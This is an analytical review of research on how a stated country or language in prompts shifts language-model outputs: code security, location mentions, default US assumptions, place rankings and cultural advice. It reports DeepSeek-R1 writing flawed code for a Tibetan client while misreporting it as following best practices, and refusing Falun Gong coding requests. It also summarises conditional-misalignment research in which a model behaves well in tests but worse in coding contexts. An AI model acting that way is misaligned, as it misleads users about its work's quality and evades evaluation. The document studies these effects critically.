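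The third suggestion is a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. In the press release's example, the model scores evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately and explains each score. In tests by RAND, an American research organization, a single rubric reduced automated graders' errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. Those tests did not concern the author's country, and Germani and Spitale's experiment used only the agreement scale. Repeating the experiment with the four criteria would show whether a model that rejects a Chinese author's support for Taiwan also gives the argument a lower score for logic.

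## A location in the system prompt: code security and open-ended writing

DeepSeek rejected a statement on Taiwan, a topic in Chinese politics, because its author was supposedly Chinese. Two experiments instead added a location to the prompt for tasks that have nothing to do with where the user is, such as writing a payment form or a metaphor about time. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike measured how often a model's code was insecure. Col and Chan measured how often a model's reply mentioned the location.

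### Code for a client in Tibet

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, 50 coding tasks in ten areas such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Most versions then added a type of client, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests. They ran the downloadable model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have influenced the results.

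With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system (software that runs equipment such as pumps or power grids) based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

One published example used a prompt for PHP code to handle PayPal payments. The code was secure when the prompt didn't mention a client. When the client was "a financial institution based in Tibet", the model wrote secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, yet described the result as following "PayPal's best practices". These flaws would harm a client anywhere, so an increase in them caused by the word "Tibet" would be a clear speaker effect.

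But the two prompts behind the headline figures differ in both the type of client and the place. A model might write worse code for any industrial control system, wherever it was. To isolate the effect of Tibet, the comparison should be with a prompt for an industrial control system with no stated location.

CrowdStrike almost certainly ran that version but didn't report the result in its post. The published list has 12 general options for the client and 9 for the place or group, each including "none". Pairing them makes 108 prompts, and 13 named organizations bring the total to 121.

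The missing figure appears to be 22.8%. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which summarizes a Washington Post report on the research, gives this as the share of flawed code for an industrial control system. If both figures use the same definition of a flaw, the type of client accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points and Tibet for the other 4.4. Adding Tibet would then have raised the rate by 19% rather than almost 50%.

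Even that difference could be due to chance. Each version of the prompt had 250 runs, so 22.8% and 27.2% correspond to 57 and 68 vulnerable responses. If we treat the responses as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −3 to 12 percentage points. Comparing the results task by task would probably narrow the interval, but CrowdStrike has not published results for each task.

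### One result out of 121

Some of the 120 modified prompts were bound to score well above the baseline by chance. If they all had a true rate of 19%, the highest would still come out at around 25%. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out particularly bad results. Uren notes that the company gave no rates for Taiwan, for Hong Kong, or for Tibet with other types of client, and assumes that those rates were lower.

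CrowdStrike does report that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) led to significantly less secure code. If the company combined all 12 client options, it had about 3,000 responses for Tibet, enough to detect a difference of two or three percentage points. That would be much stronger evidence than the single figure of 27.2%. But the company doesn't give the combined rates in its post or explain how it accounted for the number of comparisons.

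The largest reported increase involved a militant group rather than a region. According to Tom's Hardware, the share of flawed code rose to 42.1% when the client was Islamic State. DeepSeek refused 61% of those requests, so the figure probably rests on about 100 responses. The Tibetan bank is the more worrying case because nothing about it suggests a harmful purpose, whereas few people would object to a model writing poor software for Islamic State.

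Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator also scored 85 of the responses, and the automated judge's accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of vulnerable code it caught, was 0.89. Its errors matter less if they are equally common for every prompt. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge was shown the client and the place. If it was, it may have scored code more harshly when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system or Tibet.

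CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells security software and its post ends with an offer of a free trial. That doesn't suggest the numbers are wrong, but it makes the full results more important to see. The post compares DeepSeek's baseline with those of two Western models but doesn't give the Western models' rates for Tibet, so a reader can't tell whether the effect is specific to DeepSeek.

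### Possible causes

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow these rules taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

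The suggestion draws on research into emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how such behavior can depend on context. Researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behavior. The model seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. The experiment doesn't show that political training would have the same effect.

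Tom's Hardware also lists a simpler possibility, that the training data contained more good examples from American programmers than from Tibetan ones. If so, the model should also write worse code for a client in Bhutan or Greenland. CrowdStrike's list consisted of the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and the South China Sea, and included no foreign place that is both little known for software and politically unremarkable. Adding one would help to separate the two explanations.

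DeepSeek-R1's refusals are easier to connect to politics. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, the model's written reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and then set out a detailed plan for the code, but the final reply was only an apology and a refusal. The researchers had added no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

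### Attempts to repeat the result

An independent attempt to reproduce the code finding failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, tested two of CrowdStrike's modifiers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each. A language model graded the code from 1 to 5, and later answered yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. Neither method showed a noticeable difference. A further test used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security problems, and replaced the language model grader with a program that scans code for known flaws. It showed no noticeable difference either.

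The 20-task test is limited evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 responses per prompt, the standard error of a difference between 19% and 27% is about 6 points, so the test could easily have missed an effect of the reported size. The grader also rated about 85% of the control code as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike's post omits many details of the design and that the team had no background in security. The test on 282 samples avoids some of these problems and gives a better reason to doubt CrowdStrike's finding.

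The closest larger study is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), which used almost the same system prompt with four newer Chinese models and one American model. It mainly compared a prompt that named no client with one that named a US government agency. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6.

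This comparison has the same weakness as CrowdStrike's, because "a US government agency" changes both the type of client and the country. *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists a Chinese government agency, which would have made a better comparison, and "a financial institution based in Tibet" among the other clients tested, but includes no vulnerability score for either. Because of refusals, the researchers could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. If a model refuses different tasks for different clients, the remaining code is not a fair sample for either client.

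Booz Allen is a defense contractor that promotes its own tools for evaluating AI models, and it recommends banning Chinese models from government work. It says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the published evidence was insufficient to verify the causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told Fox News that he found the study credible but thought the difference in security was probably not that large in practice.

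### How often models mention the user's country

Col and Chan studied a milder effect, which they call location leakage: a model mentions the user's country in reply to a request that has nothing to do with geography. They combined 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", with each of 193 countries, for a total of 19,300 prompts. The leakage rate is the share of replies that name the country in the prompt:

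leakage rate = replies that name the supplied country / all replies

The location appeared in a short user profile above the request, in the system prompt, or in both. The table gives the leakage rate for each method.

| Model | System prompt | User profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
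| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |

With no location in the prompt, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model. For Llama, that was 8 replies out of 19,300, compared with 6,121 when the location appeared in both places. Col and Chan describe the change from 0.04% to 31.7% as a 793-fold increase, though the counts give a ratio of 765. Both ratios are large mainly because the baseline is tiny, and they don't measure how often users would notice. When the location was only in the system prompt, roughly one reply in three from Llama and one in 26 from Claude named the country.

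When a user in Kiribati, a Pacific island country, asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3 wrote "Time is a tide in Kiribati". Gemini set the plot of an action film in Sydney for an Australian user. The effect also appeared in a separate set of 52 creative writing prompts, where Qwen3's rate rose from 0.5% to 21.3% with both methods.

The wording of the prompt may have encouraged this. One version of the system prompt included the instruction to "avoid being generic", and adding a local detail is an easy way to follow it. None of the prompts specified whether to use or ignore the location. An obvious first fix would be to add "Mention the user's location only if it is relevant", but the experiment didn't test such an instruction.

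Col and Chan instead tried further training. They gave Llama and Qwen3 examples in which the same neutral reply followed every country, to teach them to ignore the location. Llama's rate went from 13.74% to 13.56% and Qwen3's from 12.80% to 12.88%, changes small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the behavior is deeply rooted in the models' original training. The result shows that this training failed, but another method or a plain instruction might work.

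### What the count includes

A program counted the leaks by searching for the country's name or any word of more than three letters in that name. This misses a reply that mentions Sydney but not Australia, as well as any change in food, customs or slang. Col and Chan also cut each reply to 500 characters, so a country named later would not count. But "islands" could count as a leak for a user in the Solomon Islands, even in a story set somewhere else.

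The second problem could affect comparisons between regions. Leakage was highest for Oceania on average in all five models, and two of its countries have "Islands" in their names. With a location in the system prompt, Claude's rate was 1.62 times its global average for Oceania (roughly 6% of replies) and 0.75 times for Asia (roughly 3%). Across countries, leakage had no significant association with income or internet use. It was slightly lower where more people went on to higher education, but the correlation of −0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation between countries.

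The control replaced the country with "Unknown" to separate the effect of having a location field from the effect of a particular country. Llama's leakage rate was 0.48% with the profile, 2.23% with the system prompt and 2.86% with both, or 12 to 72 times the baseline. Col and Chan conclude that the format of the prompt affects the output even when the prompt specifies no location.

Some replies support this, since Llama wrote about "the kingdom of Unknown" and vacation spots for "Unknown locals". But the control counted replies containing the word "Unknown", while the baseline counted country names, so the ratio of the two rates doesn't show how much more often the model mentioned a place. A story could also use the word in its ordinary sense, as in "Unknown Caller". A better baseline would be how often "Unknown" appears when the prompt has no location field. A separate count of real countries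 would show whether the field makes the model write about places more often in general.

The paper's Llama results for the user profile with a real country are also inconsistent. They list 1,714 leaks in 19,300 replies and a rate of 22.29%, but 1,714 out of 19,300 is 8.9%, and a 22.29% rate would require about 4,302 leaks. The 22.3% figure appears elsewhere in the paper, so the count may be wrong or may come from a smaller sample of about 7,700 replies. The counts and rates for the other two methods agree, so the 31.7% result is unaffected.

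### When mentioning a place makes a reply worse

A metaphor about the tide in Kiribati may be as good as any other, and a user there might prefer it. Col and Chan acknowledge that many applications are supposed to adapt replies to the user's location. They did not rate the quality of the replies, so a higher leakage rate for one country doesn't mean that users there got worse writing.

Mentioning the country would be a fault if it interfered with the request. One prompt asked for a sentence with at least two R-colored vowels, the sound in the American pronunciation of "bird". For a user in Kyrgyzstan, Llama wrote about residents of Bishkek, the capital, and a nearby rug market. The sentence fails if it lacks the required sounds, whether or not it mentions Bishkek. The rug market might also strike a Kyrgyz reader as a cliché, which a search for country names can't detect. Readers could compare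 replies written with and without the location and judge which better met the request. They should include people from the country concerned, who would be more likely to notice a stereotype.

Leakage can compromise users' privacy and limit their choices even if a model writes equally well for every country. A user who never mentioned a location might be disturbed to find their country in a poem, or might send the text to someone who shouldn't know where they are. A novelist who wants settings from around the world might also tire of repeated local references.

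### OpenAI's promise about localization

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localization to change the language or tone of a reply but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The company published it in February, while testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum.

Under this standard, ChatGPT could use a Kenyan example to explain inflation to someone in Kenya, but it couldn't change the definition. The standard is less clear about fiction, because setting an action film in Sydney changes more than the tone but doesn't change any facts. GPT-5-nano's leakage rate of 9% to 12% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models violate the standard. Writing worse code isn't clearly a change in facts either, but falsely claiming that the code is secure, as DeepSeek did to the Tibetan bank, would be.

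OpenAI also promises that when a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it will tell users in the reply what kind of information is missing and why. Users who asked DeepSeek-R1 for code for Falun Gong and received only an apology got no such explanation.

OpenAI's prohibitions on severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance, apply wherever its models are used, but these promises, including the one about tone and facts, cover only products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. A company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model and adds "for a user in Tibet" to the system prompt would have to test for itself whether the answers change.

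## Which country a model assumes when none is stated

If a developer leaves the user's location out of the prompt, the model can't react to it, but the answers to some questions depend on the country. For example, when asked "When does the fiscal year start?", a model could correctly give October 1 for the US government, July 1 for Australia's, April 1 for India's or January 1 for Germany's. A model that simply replies "October 1" has defaulted to the United States. An Australian who asks will get the same reply as an American but won't be able to use it.

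The blind condition of a paired test, in which the prompt names no country, is therefore less neutral than it looks. If a model assumes the United States in that condition, it will give the same answer to the blind and American versions, and only naming other countries will appear to change its answer.

A model that assumes the wrong country can give users bad advice. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians. A model can also apply the wrong professional standards, such as American medical guidelines for a patient who lives elsewhere.

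### One question, many correct answers

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test built from 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as when the fiscal year starts, what the emergency number is and what shape a stop sign is. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. This produced 49 combinations of language and country, and 2,156 answers. The translations had to leave the country ambiguous. In Hebrew, for example, the annotators used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", which would have implied Israel.

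The researchers gave 32 models each question with no instructions, and another model identified the answers in each reply. They measured the default to the United States in the 11 languages other than English:

US default = share of replies containing the US answer − share expected from overlap

The score subtracts the expected share of US answers because countries can share an answer. The drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may simply be right. On average, 50% of replies contained the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, for a score of 0.24. Scores ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

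Most of these replies included a correct local answer. In 17.5% of all replies, the model added the American answer to the local one, as when a reply in Korean listed the telephone codes of South Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, there were several possible local answers and the model chose the one that matched the American answer. For example, 911 is the correct emergency number for a Spanish speaker in Mexico, but not for one in Spain, where the number is 112. The American answer replaced the local one in 6.5% of replies. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution.

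The score also penalizes some good replies. The United States is one of the 20 countries in the Spanish part of the test, so a reply in Spanish that correctly dated all 20 constitutions would include the US answer and score 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, on that question, almost the maximum. A reply that only asked which country the user meant would lower the model's score because it would contain no answer. In the main test, 18% of replies from instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) contained no answer that the judge recognized, and for one model it was 51%.

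Nine of the 44 questions are about language, such as what the first letter of the alphabet is. A model that answers with the English alphabet when asked in Hebrew has assumed the wrong language, which is not quite the same as assuming the wrong country. The default was strongest for questions about the state and the country (0.30) and weakest for questions about law (0.05). But only three questions are about law, so that result is weak evidence about legal advice.

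### Countries that share a language

A question's language often fits several countries, so Mor-Lan and colleagues compared how often models gave each country's answers with how often they would if they treated all the countries equally. In Spanish, the models favored answers from the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over those from Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favored France over Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali. In English, they favored the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

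Countries with more speakers of the language generally did better. Having ten times as many speakers was associated with an increase of only 0.19 in a country's ratio, where 1 means equal treatment. The number of speakers explained about 41% of the variation between countries.

Some preference for large countries is reasonable if the model has to guess, since a person writing in Spanish is more likely to be from Mexico than from Honduras. But a model that always guesses the most likely country will be wrong for Hondurans whenever the two countries' answers differ, even though its accuracy across all Spanish speakers could still be high.

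### What instruction tuning changes

To see where the US default comes from, the researchers compared models before and after instruction tuning. In every model family, the tuned version defaulted to the US more than the untuned one. Tuning also tended to reduce the differences between countries that share a language.

Both changes could result from tuned models listing more answers. An untuned model might answer a Spanish question for Mexico alone, while the tuned version might add Spain and the United States. Across models, the increase in the number of answers correlated very closely with the increase in the US default (0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Its correlation with the fall in regional differences was weaker (0.47) and not statistically significant.

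Mor-Lan and colleagues call the increase a "Cultural Alignment Tax", which suggests that tuning made the replies worse. The score can't show whether it did, because a reply's usefulness depends on the user's country. A list that includes Spain and the United States helps a user in Spain more than an answer for Mexico does, but neither helps a user in Honduras much.

Models can usually drop the default when they have information about the user's country. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on requests such as one for reliable mobile carriers. With no information about the user, between 8% and 11% of replies suited the user's country. When the prompt stated the country, at least 99% did. With only an indirect hint in an earlier chat, such as the user's mention of being on a panel of community leaders based in Bengaluru, between 73% and 95% did. The judge checked only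 which country a reply seemed tailored to, so a reply could pass despite factual errors about a country the model has little information on.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used English questions that people had actually put to chatbots, whereas the other tests deliberately use questions whose answers depend on the country. In about 9% of replies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used American laws, institutions or norms without being given a reason to. Web search didn't reduce the overall rate, although it reduced Gemini's. The rate is probably higher for questions that depend on the country, because the collection also includes questions that don't, such as which foods are high in protein.

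### Assumed legal systems

Wang and Suresh studied law and public services, where a reply that assumes the wrong country can be useless. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. They tested four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered under three conditions: no added system prompt, a request for a direct and concise answer from "a helpful assistant", and an instruction to "Give only one answer".

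A bilingual annotator labeled each of the 2,520 replies with the country whose system it described, without knowing which model had written it. A second person labeled 150 of the replies and agreed with the first on 83% of them. The table combines the results for the seven models.

| System prompt | Language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
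| None added | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Helpful assistant | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Only one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful assistant | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Only one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

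In English, the instruction to give only one answer tripled the share of replies about the United States, mostly by replacing comparisons and general explanations. It took away the option of covering several countries and so revealed which one the models would pick. It gave them no better reason to choose the United States, because it contained no information about the user's country. A developer who asks for short, decisive answers could therefore make models default to the United States much more often without mentioning a place.

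The "helpful assistant" prompt hardly changed the share of replies about the United States. With that prompt, general explanations replaced many of the comparisons, perhaps because it included an instruction to be concise. In Chinese, where comparisons were already rare, no system prompt changed the share of replies about China by more than about eight percentage points.

The country a model assumed depended more on the language of the prompt than on where the model was made. When the Chinese models had to give one answer in English, 81% of their replies were about the United States, compared with 70% for the American models. Under every condition, all seven models described China more often in Chinese and the United States more often in English.

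Guessing China from a prompt in Chinese can be reasonable. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and some of the wording resembles the terminology of mainland Chinese law. The English version also contains region cues, since two of its prompts use the American spelling "labor". Wang and Suresh acknowledge that differences in translation could contribute to the results. Their main concern is people for whom the guess is wrong, such as a Chinese student in Canada who asks about Canadian taxes in Chinese.

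### How ChatGPT ranks places

A model can also favor a country when the prompt names the countries to choose from. Between March and May 2025, Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions for *The silicon gaze*, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The model had to reply with one of the two names. The 311 comparisons included safety, bread and which place had smellier people, and covered countries, states, cities and neighborhoods.

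The researchers asked about each pair in both orders because the model sometimes favored whichever place came first. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other place both times, and scored zero if the choices differed. Ranking 197 countries on one quality took 38,612 questions. About 16% of the country comparisons ended in ties or refusals, most often on qualities like ugliness or stupidity.

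According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, the model tended to rank the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia above much of Africa, the Middle East, Asia and Latin America. Kerche and colleagues name five biases that they believe explain the rankings:

| Bias | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some places have little accessible text, especially in English | Sub-Saharan Africa ranks low for bread |
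| Pattern | The model repeats associations that are common in its training text | Chad ranks last for smart people |
| Averaging | The model reduces many different sources to one impression | Iran ranks first for poetry |
| Trope | The model repeats familiar stereotypes | Costa Rica ranks first for "vibes" |
| Proxy | The model replaces a vague quality with something measurable | The United States and Israel rank high for entrepreneurial spirit |

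Kerche and colleagues measured the rankings, but the five causes they propose are interpretations. They say that the categories overlap, and they did not compare the rankings with statistics or training data. Their explanations can also fit opposite results. In their account, a shortage of text lowers African countries' rankings for art but raises Iran's ranking for poetry by leaving a few famous poets to dominate. Counting how often an open model's training text mentions each country's bread or poetry could test these explanations.

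The forced choice also hides how strong a preference is. If the model considered France's bread only slightly better than every other country's, France could still win every comparison and get the maximum score of 196. When asked in an ordinary chat which country is the best in the world, ChatGPT gave a longer, softer answer with several criteria and a list of countries, but the pattern remained, since all of the countries were rich and most were Western.

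Zook said in a University of Kentucky announcement that greater transparency can expose such bias but "won't erase it". The researchers consider the bias a permanent feature of models that learn from uneven records of the world. Their experiment doesn't show that the bias is permanent, since it tested one model in English over three months.

### A default is different from a preference

The country a model assumes when none is stated can differ from the one it favors when comparing places. A model could assume American law in every legal question that doesn't name a country and still rank the United States low for safety. It could also prefer French bread without assuming that a user lives in France.

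Assuming a country and favoring it can produce the same reply. Suppose a user in Nigeria asks for "the best universities" and gets ten American ones. The model may have assumed that the user wanted to study in the United States, or it may have considered every country and ranked American universities first. Asking for the best universities "anywhere in the world" removes the need for a default, so any remaining tilt toward the United States must have another cause, perhaps a preference or the actual quality of the universities. If the list changes completely when the user asks about Nigeria, naming a country can override the default.

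The two problems also need different remedies. Asking which country the user lives in would fix an answer that uses the wrong country's fiscal year, but it would not stop a model from rating people in Chad as less intelligent.

### Asking, comparing or stating the country

Wang and Suresh recommend that when an answer depends on the country, a model ask which country the user means, briefly compare several, or say at the start which one the answer covers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models rarely asked for clarification and typically answered more than 95% of questions, even though they could recognize ambiguity.

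Asking users which country they mean gives the model the information it needs, but adds an extra turn for everyone, including those for whom the default was right. It can also make people check the replies less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Some of its replies broke a requirement that the user had stated. Participants accepted 52% of these faulty replies unchanged if the assistant had first asked about their preferences, compared with 39% if it hadn't. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reading the replies if it had asked, compared with 81 if it hadn't.

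The assistant that asked the questions also followed the preferences people had given, so the questions were not the only difference. Still, a user who has just told a chatbot "Australia" may reasonably expect the date that follows to be Australian, and may not check.

Comparing the answers for several countries avoids a follow-up question and works well when there are few possible answers. Someone who asks for the emergency number should get the common ones immediately, because a follow-up question could delay a call. For unemployment insurance, a comparison of even five countries would be long and might still leave out the user's own. LocQA's results suggest that the list would usually include the United States and often omit Honduras.

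Stating the assumption inconveniences users the least. In an invented example, 70% of the people who ask in English when the fiscal year starts live in the United States. Answering only "October 1" could mislead the other 30%, while asking which country they mean would delay everyone. Answering "In the United States, October 1" adds four words and lets the other 30% know they need to ask again. This works less well for a newcomer who doesn't realize that the rules differ between countries.

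Similarly, OpenAI's rules for its models, as quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), require a model to usually attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it, but to ask first if a wrong assumption would do too much harm. By that standard, a model should answer a general question about fiscal years and state which country it assumed, but ask for the country before filing a tax return.

Neither LocQA nor the study of legal systems distinguishes answers that state the assumed country from answers that don't. "In the United States, October 1" and "October 1" would both count as American answers, although an Australian could tell only from the first that the date may not apply to them. Recording whether each answer names its country would show how many of these assumptions users could notice themselves.

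## Country labels and language in judgments about values and history

When Wang and Suresh asked about public services in Chinese, about half of the replies described China's system, although the prompts named no country. Language could affect personal advice in a similar way if a model treats Chinese as a sign that the user holds values common in China. The sentence "I am from China" could have the same effect in any language. A test that compares an American writing in English with a Chinese user writing in Chinese changes both the language and the stated country, so it can't show which one affected the advice.

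In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) varied language and country separately. They gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message, in English or Chinese, from a friend who couldn't concentrate and had no energy. To vary the country, they used the persona of a bilingual person who had grown up in China or the United States. The models rated, from 0 to 100, how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist.

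Judging from the published averages, DeepSeek's likelihood of recommending a therapist was about 36 for the Chinese persona in Chinese and 73 for the American persona in English. Switching only the language raised the Chinese persona's figure to 67, and switching only the persona raised the Chinese-language figure to 56. Either change alone closed much of the gap, but a researcher who tested only the two changes together would have attributed all 37 points to "culture".

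In ChatGPT-4o, English raised the depression rating by 1.5 points and the American persona lowered it by 2.3, so changing both cues at once would have shown almost no difference. These shifts are small, and the experiment used only one message. DeepSeek gave a depression rating of exactly 40 every time the prompt was in Chinese, which looks more like a quirk of that model than an assessment of the friend.

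### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested separately how language and a stated country affect personal advice. The audit used ten dilemmas, such as a newly married woman whose husband wants her to quit her job, or an eldest child with aging parents and a job offer abroad. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them in English and in the country's main language, both with and without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist, putting personal choice first).

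The English version with no country served as the American baseline and averaged 4.23. The table gives the averages for the other nine countries.

| Country | Local language, no country stated | Local language, country stated | English, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
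| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Average | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

Once the prompt stated the country, the language made almost no difference on average (3.74 against 3.71). Stating the country in a prompt already in the local language lowered the average by 0.20. Language can still matter when the country isn't stated. For India, a prompt in Hindi alone lowered the score to 3.15, and adding "I am from India" lowered it only a little further. The two cues overlap, so adding the second has less effect than using it alone.

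The average effect of language was small, but the models also differed. With the country stated, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist, but this change was not statistically significant.

Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4's behavior as "sycophancy to stated identity", meaning the model follows the country a user claims and ignores the language they write in. But GPT-5.4's 0.09 is too close to Gemini's 0.14 to show that the two models work differently. Neither Claude's result nor Gemini's would clearly pass the stricter significance threshold usually applied when testing three models.

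"Sycophancy" is also an odd word for this, because most of the people in these dilemmas lean toward the individualist choice. The married woman, for example, writes "I do not want to give up my career," so more collectivist advice is further from what she wants. It is also reasonable to give a stated country more weight than the language someone writes in, since an Indian who writes in English is still Indian.

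In other tests, language can affect answers more than a stated country does. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared six models' answers with American and Chinese values. Switching from Chinese to English brought the answers 24.6% closer to American values, while asking in Chinese for an American perspective brought them 1.5% closer.

### The baseline and the survey

In English, stating a country seems to lower the audit's average by about half a point, from 4.23 to 3.71. But the baseline covers only the United States, and the judge models saw the user's country when they scored each reply, so they rated the baseline as advice to an American and the rest as advice to an Indian, a Nigerian and so on. Some of the drop could therefore come from the judges. The audit also has no version that includes "I am from the United States", which would show whether naming any country changes the advice.

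The comparison is cleaner for Nigeria because all the prompts were in English and the judges always knew the country. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score from 4.17 to about 3.78. This reflects a real change in the advice or in how the judges read it, but the evidence is ten dilemmas with one reply per model to each version.

The audit's main claim is that the models give more individualist advice than local values would predict. Jeripity Venkata converted national averages from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs, to the same 1-to-5 scale as the models' scores and subtracted them from those scores. On average, the models were 0.76 points more individualist than the survey averages, with gaps of 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan they were 0.43 points more collectivist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes.

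These gaps are unreliable. The audit uses five survey questions as benchmarks for ten dilemmas, so it compares advice about seeing a therapist with answers about the importance of religion. Some of the question numbers don't match the topics listed in the audit. Question 45, listed as attitudes to divorce, asks in the survey's 2017–2022 questionnaire whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Question 75, listed as gender roles, asks about confidence in universities. Japan ranks as the most individualist of the ten countries largely because of its top scores on question 45 and on religion, which are weak evidence about Japanese views of marriage or family duty. The comparisons between languages and country labels don't use the survey, so this problem doesn't affect them.

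### The dispute over Chinese and English prompts

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Lu, Song and Zhang reported that GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese, and more independent and analytic ones in English. An interdependent answer treats people mainly as members of a group, and a holistic one explains behavior by circumstances more than by personality. Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cultural patterns in the models. This summary comes from Sun and Wang (2025), who dispute the study in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*.

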